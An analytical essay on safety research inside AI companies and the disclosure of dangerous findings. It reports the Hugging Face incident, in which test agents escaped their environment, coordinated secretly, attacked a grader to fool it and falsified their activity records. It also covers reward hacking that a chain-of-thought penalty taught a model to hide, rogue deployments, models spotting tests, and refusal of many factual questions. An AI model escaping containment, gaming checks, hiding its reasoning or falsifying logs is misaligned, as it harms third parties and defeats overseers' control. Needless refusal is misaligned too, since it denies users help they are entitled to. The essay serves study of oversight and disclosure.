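# Safety research inside AI companies and their commitments on dangerous findings

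## Safety research inside AI companies and the kinds of dangerous finding

In-house safety research is research by an AI developer's own staff on the dangers of AI and ways to reduce them, including how the company's own products could cause serious harm. An AI developer is a company that trains its own large AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI. The staff know the models well and can examine them before anyone else does, but the company that pays them decides what happens when they find something bad. Developers have responded to this concern with public promises about how they will test their models and what they will do with the results.

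### Frontier models

Most of the research concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining frontier model* that which models qualify changes over time. A model qualifies if it matches or exceeds the most capable ones in use, so it can lose the label when better ones appear.

Laws need a fixed threshold, and legislators have based theirs on computing power. European Union law singles out models whose training took 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), while California and New York set the figure at 10²⁶. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts operations from both the original training run and any later training by the developer.

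The computing power used to train a model has turned out to be a poor measure of its ability. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news item from IT之家, reports that McCandlish also said relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026, and expects it to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Outsiders can't easily check that, because the large developers usually keep their figures secret. The claim also makes Anthropic look good, since the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers.

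Another measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to a similar one from OpenAI. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which a model learns, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. A limit based on loss alone would therefore miss any danger that arises in that stage.

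*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities, without fixed thresholds, and the boundary also shifts with the tools and permissions a model receives. This is the sense that matters for safety research, because a model that was cheap to train can be as dangerous as an expensive one. The computing figure determines which models a legal duty to report covers. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the legal definition.

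### What the research consists of and who does it

Anthropic, for example, divides its research among named teams. Its Frontier Red Team, a group that plays the attacker, tests new models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, in biology and when acting on their own. The Alignment team studies whether models pursue goals that their makers did not intend, and how to prevent this through training. The Interpretability team tries to work out how language models function internally, in the hope that researchers will not have to judge them by their answers alone. Anthropic's website lists 51 posts under alignment, 38 under the red team and 35 under interpretability.

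A further group works on safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a model. Anthropic set up a team that works mainly on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions), automated red teaming, and monitoring for misuse and for misbehaviour by the model itself. The company's safety policy (Anthropic, 2023), which it has revised several times, shows most clearly how these fit together. In October 2024 the company described a planned defence in four layers. Access controls would adjust the restrictions to the customer. Classifiers, which are AI models that sort text into harmful and harmless, would screen prompts and answers as they appeared. In a slower check, a cheap model would scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. The last layer would be a procedure for patching newly discovered jailbreaks quickly.

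Much safety research also takes place outside AI companies. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of the field's publications, drew on a list of 35 research groups. The list includes Anthropic, Google and Meta, but also university centres such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, non-profit organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. Outside assessors are people and organisations that test a developer's models or examine its conduct without being its employees. The distinction between them and staff may become less clear. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced a plan to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside its offices, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

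Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found 383 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and 795 from six American universities, all published between January 2020 and March 2025. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the universities did. Company research concentrated increasingly on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes issues that arise in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial advice.

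Strauss and colleagues attribute that neglect largely to commercial incentives. But the universities' figure was only 6%, and they have no product to protect, so incentives are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lack of data, which Strauss and colleagues also stress, probably explains more of the neglect at universities, since only the developers hold the records of how people use their systems. The count also leaves out non-profits and governments. It omits research that companies did but never published, which is the research one would most like to see when dangerous findings are the concern.

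It is also unclear how many people do this work. In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Such estimates depend heavily on who counts as a safety researcher, since an engineer who spends half the week on a misuse filter may or may not be included.

### Four kinds of dangerous finding

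A dangerous finding is either a research result showing that a model can do or has done serious harm, or knowledge that someone could use to do harm. This definition covers four distinct kinds of finding.

One kind of dangerous finding is that a developer's own model has a dangerous ability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Findings about ability are often failures to establish safety rather than proof of danger, which leaves a company some room to argue about whether it has found anything.

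Another kind of dangerous finding is misbehaviour by the model. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a reassuring result about its abilities is less reliable, and dangerous abilities may go unnoticed until after release.

Some findings concern incidents that have already harmed someone. Strauss and colleagues cite Character.ai, which faces lawsuits alleging that its chatbots encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to them. In any such suit, a court still has to decide what happened, but the developer's logs may already show it.

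The remaining kind is knowledge that is dangerous in anyone's hands, whatever model or person it came from. The standard example is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this general phenomenon an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, although that can also do damage.

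A model's abilities, misbehaviour and incidents are facts about a product. Its developer has a duty to disclose them, because customers, governments and other developers can protect themselves only if they know, and silence mostly benefits the seller. A pathogen sequence is itself dangerous, and each additional reader adds a little to the risk, which is a reason to tell few people. A developer that tests whether its model can help make a weapon may well end up with both kinds of finding, since others need to know the test score but the transcript of a successful attempt is close to a set of instructions for making the weapon.

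SB 53 draws roughly these distinctions. A large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. A developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of such incidents mostly covers harm that has already occurred, but it also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if no one is injured, when this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The law allows developers to redact hazardous knowledge on grounds of public safety or national security.

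The legal duty is much narrower than the moral argument. The statute defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage, so harm to one teenager would not qualify. Disclosure also need not be public. Incident reports go to the state and are exempt from California's public records law.

Bostrom's own categories provide grounds for objecting to the division. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the pathogen sequence. An idea hazard can arise from a general idea without the details, and sometimes just demonstrating that something is possible helps an adversary who wants to repeat it. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially potent option among things already known. On this view, even announcing that a model can help with biological weapons is a small information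 hazard as well as a warning.

That is true, but it is of limited use to a company. Bostrom also observes that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire because adversaries infer that it is valuable, and that policies restricting information have often served special interests. A developer has such an interest whenever a finding would hurt sales. It therefore makes sense to ask exactly what an attacker would gain from each withheld passage. SB 53 contains a weak version of that check. A developer that redacts something must describe what it removed and why, as far as the concern behind the redaction permits, and must keep the full text for five years.

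### A mixed case: the model that finds software flaws

Some findings belong to two kinds at once. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) recounts that when the company launched its model Claude Mythos Preview, it showed that the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software the company pointed it at. The public should hear about this dangerous ability. Each vulnerability is also a hazard, since anyone who learns of it before it is fixed can use it to break in.

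The division still works if it is applied to each piece of information rather than to the finding as a whole. The developer can announce the ability immediately in general terms. It can then report each flaw to whoever maintains the software and publish the flaw after it is repaired, a practice security researchers call coordinated disclosure. Anthropic followed this practice in 2026 with an attack on a proposed digital signature scheme, though it left open what researchers should do when a model breaks a system already in use. Coordinated disclosure works only if the flaw can be repaired and someone can repair it in time.

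A particular flaw loses most of its danger once users have installed the patch, but the ability to find flaws remains, and other developers acquire it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber abilities. A developer that kept quiet about what its model could do would thus have a few months at most before attackers had something similar, and defenders would spend those months unprepared. The case for early warning about this sort of ability seems to me considerably stronger than the case for silence.

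### Safety frameworks and system cards

Developers deal with these matters mainly in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a published policy on which model capabilities call for which precautions. It usually names capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, and describes the tests for them. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, and these dealt mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously. Many of the measures are voluntary, and developers revise their frameworks. Anthropic's had reached version 3.3 by May 2026. A system card is the safety document that a developer issues with a particular model, and it reports the test results. Both documents are relevant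 when a developer has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

### Two separate questions

In both documents the developer does the testing and reports the results, but who should test and what must be disclosed are separate questions. Strauss and colleagues point to medicines, cars and aircraft, where independent testing exists alongside mandatory disclosure. Where the research should be done depends on who has the access, skill and freedom to do it well, while what a developer should disclose depends on the kind of finding. Someone can support safety research inside the companies and still want them to disclose every result about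 their models, or prefer outside assessors and expect them to keep a pathogen recipe secret.

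## Whether safety research has to be done where the models are built

The usual case for keeping safety research inside AI companies is an argument from access. It runs as follows:

1. The important questions about AI risk concern the strongest models and how developers train them.
2. Only a developer's own staff can see those models and the records of their training.
3. Companies use safety results only when the researchers sit close to the people who build the models.
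4. So safety research has to happen inside the companies.

If the claims about importance and visibility are true, outsiders can't do the research that matters most. The claim about closeness needs a separate answer, because it implies that companies would ignore good outside research even if outsiders could do it. Each claim is partly true. The visibility claim, that only staff can see, is the weakest because the companies decide who gets access.

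### Whether the important questions concern the strongest models

Dangerous abilities usually show up first in the strongest models, and a company may use such a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. In July 2026, during tests of hacking skills at OpenAI, AI agents (models that act on their own with software tools) escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the model that did most of this was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. No customer or university could have tested it beforehand.

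How a model was trained also matters to safety research. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, an informal note from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examines which training stage gives the Gemini models their safety-relevant behaviour. To the team's surprise, most of it seemed to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. Someone with only the finished model sees only the combined effect of all the stages. The team also ran automated graders over Gemini's responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of AI Studio, a Google product, and outsiders have no such records.

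But many important questions are about ordinary use, an area that company papers neglect, according to Strauss and colleagues. Studying these questions requires released products and their users, and an unreleased prototype would add little. Outsiders can also wait for open-weight models to catch up, which Epoch AI estimates takes about half a year for cyber abilities. That is too late for a warning, but most research into how a problem arises can wait that long.

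### A training accident at Google

The best recent evidence that company staff can see things nobody else can comes from Google. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's safety work on its new model, alongside Google's much longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A short passage in the longer report discusses what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) highlighted this passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the discussion forum LessWrong.

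Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. One common kind is reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that earns a good grade without doing the task properly. Models often mention the shortcut in their reasoning, but if training penalises this, they may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

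Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. To estimate the effect, the company went back to a small training run that was not part of any production model. During that run, hacking-related terms became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the increase in unmentioned shortcuts.

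Anyone testing only the finished model would have found that it seldom talked about cheating, and might have taken that as good news. To see the problem, researchers needed the model's solutions and reasoning from different points in training, and a second run to compare them with. They also had to know that the penalty had been applied in the wrong place, a detail of the training set-up that no outside assessor would have thought to ask about.

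The same case weakens the claim that the important questions concern the strongest models, because the run that Google analysed was small. Outsiders can often study the mechanism behind such a finding on their own models. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned reward hacking in its production training went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute followed this up outside any company's production training in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They found some of the effect, and released their code and some saved versions of the models so that others could check.

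An independent laboratory can find out whether penalising a model's reasoning teaches it to conceal things, but not whether this has happened to a particular commercial model, which is mostly what customers and governments need to know. Premise 2 is true of questions about particular commercial models as long as the company keeps its records private.

### What outsiders can do with the access they get

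Some outside research needs no privileged access. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that the many people who use and probe released systems find flaws that a developer's staff miss, but lack a safe way to report them. A tester who gets a model to misbehave may be breaking the terms of service, and risks losing the account or facing legal action. Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that protect testers acting in good faith, and a shared channel for passing reports on to every company affected. A shared channel matters because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others, and a company's staff are unlikely to notice this when they mostly test their own products.

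Developers can also let their closest competitors test their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025. Each company ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, and each relaxed some of its usual filters for the other's tests. They published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own Claude models to cooperate with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, whereas OpenAI's own models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Neither company saw the other's training records or unreleased models. Each had also developed its tests on its own models, which makes the comparisons shaky.

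Anthropic tried a different form of outside review the same year. For its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, it asked METR and an internal team that stress-tests the company's alignment work to review its reasoning (Anthropic, 2025). It published both reviews with the report but redacted some of the report's text.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw chains of thought, and to unpublished information about how the companies used and monitored AI internally. METR examined whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not have made it robust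 against serious efforts to stop it. METR also documented 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

That is hard to reconcile with the claim that only staff can see the strongest models. A single company's staff also could not have written this report, because no developer shows such material to its competitors.

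The companies still kept considerable control. A company could withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its unpublished information, and nobody outside would have learned that it had taken part. A participant could also redact or anonymise any unpublished detail about itself, and METR would mention a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR describes this as an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports for approval.

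Companies' ability to leave without disclosure most limits what a reader can conclude. If five companies had joined and the one with the worst results had left, the published report would have looked the same as if four had joined and stayed. There is no sign that this happened, but under these rules nobody outside could tell.

METR says that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected both the pilot's rules and its own judgement calls as the pilot went on. It held back some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though these would have helped customers choose a developer and legislators decide which companies to worry about. METR stands by its conclusions and acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to hold companies robustly to account.

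### Two reports on the Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face incident allows a closer comparison, because company staff and outsiders both investigated it and published on the same day, 26 August 2026. OpenAI published the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), sets out what the three investigators could establish in six days on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. Forlini (2026) compared the two reports for Fortune in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

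| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Investigators | OpenAI staff, with outside advisers such as the security firm CrowdStrike checking key findings | Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research |
| Period | From early May to the response in late July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the data from 7 July onwards |
| Main subject | The sequence of events, the security failures, the response and the plan of action | What the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together |
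| Notable gaps | The exact prompt that the agents received | Safeguards, OpenAI's handling of the incident, and causes in training |
| Control of the text | OpenAI | The investigators, but OpenAI could redact anything not already public |

OpenAI set most of the terms. It chose the dates, and the parties agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the other, about whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair and the answer was informative, since perhaps 30–40% of the test's targets were impossible to break into in the prescribed way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The answer was also likely to shift some of the blame away from OpenAI.

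The three investigators first had two days at the end of July. They noted in their drafts that the data had gaps, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August. On the first visits they worked with about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. The agents had found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store, and for the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 records, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Wijk and colleagues say the return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report considerably.

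The investigators also checked whether their data was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board, tried to trace each one to an agent in their records, and estimated from the results that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An outsider who depends on a company for data can thus sometimes test whether the company has handed over enough. The test worked here because the investigators could compare two separate sets of data, the messages and the agents' own records.

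Other limits were harder to get around. The outsiders could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI assistants built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say these assistants were often unreliable and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out that the assistants had misled them on purpose. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it supplied computing credits worth roughly $400,000.

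Wijk and colleagues' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty on intellectual property grounds, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. It commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they disclose. Readers have to take their word for this, but the investigators saw the material and were not OpenAI employees.

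Each report contained information the other lacked. OpenAI traced the trouble back to May, two months before the break-in, and described its own failures to respond. The outsiders established that roughly 1,200 agents took part on the message board and 700 in the attack. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. This corrected many press accounts, which had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers. The agents could already produce those answers by the time of the attack. OpenAI described the behaviour more mildly, as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test. The outsiders also described the agents' instructions in general terms, whereas OpenAI left the prompt out of its report, as Forlini points out.

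Neither report verifies the other. The outsiders did not see OpenAI's text before it was published, and confirming its claims was not part of their task, so their report is not an independent audit of OpenAI's account.

Critics objected that an investigation on these terms was not independent. OpenAI chose the period, had to agree to the questions, could redact unpublished information, and decides whether to invite anyone next time. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, partly concede the point. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced their decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

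The criticism is right about the terms, but the outsiders still reported serious findings. They said that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records the outsiders examined contained small falsified parts. One of the investigators, in a personal account on Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot, perhaps the last. The terms let the investigators be frank about the models, but did not let them assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, whether it had investigated properly or whether its remedies would work, so the public has only the company's own account of those matters.

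METR had asked for much more shortly after the incident became public. It called on AI companies to keep systematic records of such events and to open the most serious ones to investigations led, or at least reviewed in depth, by independent researchers. According to The Decoder's summary, the researchers should be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They should also have complete records and be able to interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. For the most thorough investigations, they would also want the company to train versions of the model with parts of the data removed, to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

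At OpenAI, the investigators got most of the records and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not run the main model, and how the behaviour had arisen in training was out of scope. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but this one had six days. OpenAI could have granted most of what was missing. It had reasons to refuse, since more time would have taken up staff attention and access to training data would have exposed trade secrets. These reasons differ from the argument from access, which is that outsiders are unable to do the work.

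### Whether being close to the builders gets results used

The claim that companies use safety results only when the researchers work close to the builders has some merit. Only the developer can change how it trains a model or what its agents have permission to do. Google's staff could take their finding about hidden shortcuts straight to the people who run the company's training. An outside group with the same result would have had to persuade a company to listen, and might not have known enough to say which training process to fix.

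Being close to the models did not help much at OpenAI in the weeks before the attack, though. By OpenAI's account, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to the hacking test and found the message board again. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the software store. They took the store offline, and over the next day the company blocked the weaknesses it knew of and told the software's maker. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the events that led to the break-in at Hugging Face began the next day.

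Staff acted on the security hole, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not register that agents were organising among themselves, even though people elsewhere in the company had seen it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Working at the same company is not enough, because an important result can still get lost between two teams.

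Hugging Face saw the consequences before OpenAI's staff did. It found the intrusion in its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, Forlini reports, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, but the company did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face could see the harm but not its cause, while OpenAI had records of the cause that it had not connected with the harm.

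Companies have also used work by outsiders. OpenAI says the investigation by METR and Redwood informed its own analysis. An Anthropic employee started a collaboration in which METR attacked the company's systems for monitoring its agents, and METR reports some of the findings. In both cases someone inside the company wanted the result and could pass it on. Premise 3 requires more than this, and an outside group can meet the weaker condition if the company gives it a contact with the authority to act.

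### Four ways to arrange access

If outsiders can do much of the work once they have access, the practical question is what kind of access to give them. The main arrangements differ in how long the researchers stay, whom they answer to and what they can see.

A company can rely on its own staff alone for safety research. If the company keeps records and gives them access, they can see every training run and every alarm, and they know the systems well enough to notice when something is odd. Probably only they would find a problem like Google's misdirected penalty. But they can't see what happens at other developers, so they may mistake an industry-wide problem for a local one. They also can't prove to the public that they looked hard, because the company controls both the research and how it is reported.

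Visiting assessors come for a set period with an agreed list of questions, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. They can check a company's account against its records, and a group that visits several companies can see patterns that none of them sees alone. In October 2026 METR also published a test of the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. But visitors usually arrive because someone already knows of something to examine. They miss whatever falls outside the agreed dates and questions, and they depend on staff speaking to them openly. Speaking openly may have become harder since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, in a dispute that partly concerned dealings with METR.

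Resident assessors would work inside the company for longer while answering to another organisation. Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators in its offices, and METR's exercise at the company was an early trial of this arrangement. Residents would see routine work as well as serious failures. A resident at OpenAI might have heard about the message board in May or questioned the decision of 27 June. The company would presumably still decide which trade secrets residents could publish. Residents may also become friendly with the people they are supposed to judge, and there is too little experience so far to say how serious that problem is.

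The remaining option is a separate institute, with its own staff and budget, that developers give access to their models. The UK AI Security Institute is the best-known example. Such an institute can run the same tests on models from several companies and repeat a company's experiment on other models, as Golechha and colleagues did. Developers already accept outside testing in several areas. Google, for example, lists independent external testing of Gemini 4 Argon for biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. But an outside institute sees much less of how a company trains its models, how it uses them internally and which alarms its staff have ignored, unless the company shares this information or the law requires it to admit auditors.

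How much an institute can see also depends on what access to the model it gets. If it saw only the answers, it could not tell whether the model had stopped taking shortcuts or had only stopped mentioning them. With the raw chain of thought, which four developers gave METR in early 2026, it could compare the model's written reasoning with its actions and measure how many of its shortcuts it does not mention. It still could not learn that the model left them out because of a misdirected penalty.

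## Whether a safety-minded company should build the most capable models

People who want to study the most capable models can ask the makers for access, or they can start a company and build such models themselves. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 because they thought it gave too little attention to safety, and they chose to build their own models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need for safety research on frontier systems as a major reason for the company's existence. OpenAI's Charter had made a similar case for staying at the frontier in 2018.

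The argument has three premises:

1. Someone will build very capable AI even if a careful company abstains.
2. A careful developer at the front learns more about the risks, and it influences rivals and governments.
3. These gains outweigh the harm that its presence does by speeding up the race.

Most of the essay is about what a developer can learn from large models. It admits that safety-minded research might speed up dangerous technology, and calls this a difficult trade-off, but doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

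### Whether someone else would build it anyway

Anthropic expects very capable AI because models improve predictably when developers train them with more computing power and data. Several of its future founders described these patterns, called scaling laws, in 2019. Any company with enough money can train models the same way. The essay concedes that a transition lasting centuries might be preferable, but says the company has to prepare for the outcomes it expects.

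That expectation is partly self-fulfilling. By the essay's own account, the people who worked out the scaling laws also led the training of GPT-3, so they helped start the race they expected to continue. Each company that continues because it expects its rivals to continue gives them a reason to do the same. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described the people there as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no one else will act responsibly.

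The usual reply, that one company can't end the race by leaving it, is true. It is a reason not to quit alone, but not a reason to refuse a joint slowdown. Several developers might still slow down together, and Coxon thinks the Hugging Face attack has made such agreements between American companies more likely. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, is also optimistic about the technical side of a joint slowdown. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he says that political will and legal cover are missing, since companies that agreed to restrain themselves could face antitrust claims. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed ways to slow development.

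A related claim is that if safety-minded companies abstained, only careless ones would build the most capable models. Whether this is true depends on where the staff, customers and investors would go. If Anthropic closed, some of its safety researchers would probably join rivals and might make them more careful.

Whether a safety-minded company should build the most capable models also depends on how careless its rivals are, and a company that justifies its lead by their faults isn't a neutral judge of that. Shaya Zarkesh, who led an internal infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in the late summer of 2026, fears that the company has an institutional incentive to judge its competitors' intentions harshly, especially OpenAI's, though Zarkesh also sees historical reasons for the distrust. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) reports these views, relaying a Business Insider story.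 When the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, Claude models did not perform consistently more safely than OpenAI's.

### What a developer learns at the front

Anthropic gives four reasons why safety research needs large models. Some serious problems may arise only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on capable models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Researchers also have to see how methods change as models grow, because their main concern is future models. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, the company expects that proving it would require working on them.

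Other parts of the same essay weaken this case. Anthropic planned to study deception and similar dangers by deliberately training them into models too small to do much harm, and said it would not do this with models capable of serious harm. Its early successes in understanding how language models work internally also came from small models. But researchers still need a large model to find out whether a problem that a small one shows to be possible arises at that scale.

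None of the four reasons requires a company to have the strongest model on the market. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began releasing Claude to the public once the gap between the model and the best public systems had narrowed. A developer can therefore get much of the research benefit without pushing rivals to hurry.

Anthropic later moved away from this approach, according to *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). At first the company was unsure whether to do capability research. Then it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. The research case for pushing the frontier is much weaker than the case for having a large model. Money probably explains part of the change, since large models are expensive and customers tend to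 pay for the best one.

How much the research is worth also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If it is easy, Anthropic reasons, catastrophe is unlikely whatever the company does. The strategy does the most good in intermediate cases, where the danger is real but a large scientific effort can overcome it. If the problem is close to impossible, the company should collect evidence that safety methods fail and warn others. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly thinks the company looks good if its approaches can solve the problem, but that things look grim for everyone if the problem is much too hard for them.

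### Influence on rivals

Amodei defends the company's pace with what he calls a "race to the top," in which a leading developer's safety advances eventually spread to the others. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the 2023 essay, Andy Matuschak complained that the essay never explains why other companies would pay attention to published safety work. He also found nothing in it about the incentives of founders, funders and employees, all of whom he expected to gain from going faster. IT之家 reports that Zarkesh thinks the race to the top has failed because Anthropic alienated the people it hoped to influence and did not talk to them enough.

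Some evidence supports Amodei's view. Other developers published safety frameworks in the two years after Anthropic's first one. But governments were also asking for such documents, so it is hard to know how much Anthropic's example contributed.

Ideas also spread to companies from groups that build no frontier models. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay by a researcher about to join a frontier company's safety team, observes that most of the promising research programmes began outside the companies. Its most recent example is AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. Redwood Research pioneered this field. But unlike Redwood, a developer with its own product can show competitors that a safety method works in a system that millions of people use. That helps most with methods that companies might otherwise avoid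 because of their cost or inconvenience.

### Safety methods that make better products

Some safety methods also make models easier to sell. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. RLHF makes a model less likely to produce abuse. It also makes the model follow instructions better, which is much of what customers want from an assistant. People who work on AI safety have often debated whether developing RLHF was safety research.

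Anthropic divides its research into three areas. Capability research makes models better at any kind of task, and the company generally doesn't publish it. Work on "alignment capabilities" develops training methods, such as RLHF, that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" checks whether those methods really work and looks for their failures.

Anthropic defends RLHF by pointing out that later methods built on it. One is Constitutional AI, which trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. Better-behaved models can also help with safety research, and developers may spend more on safety if they see that it makes their products more valuable.

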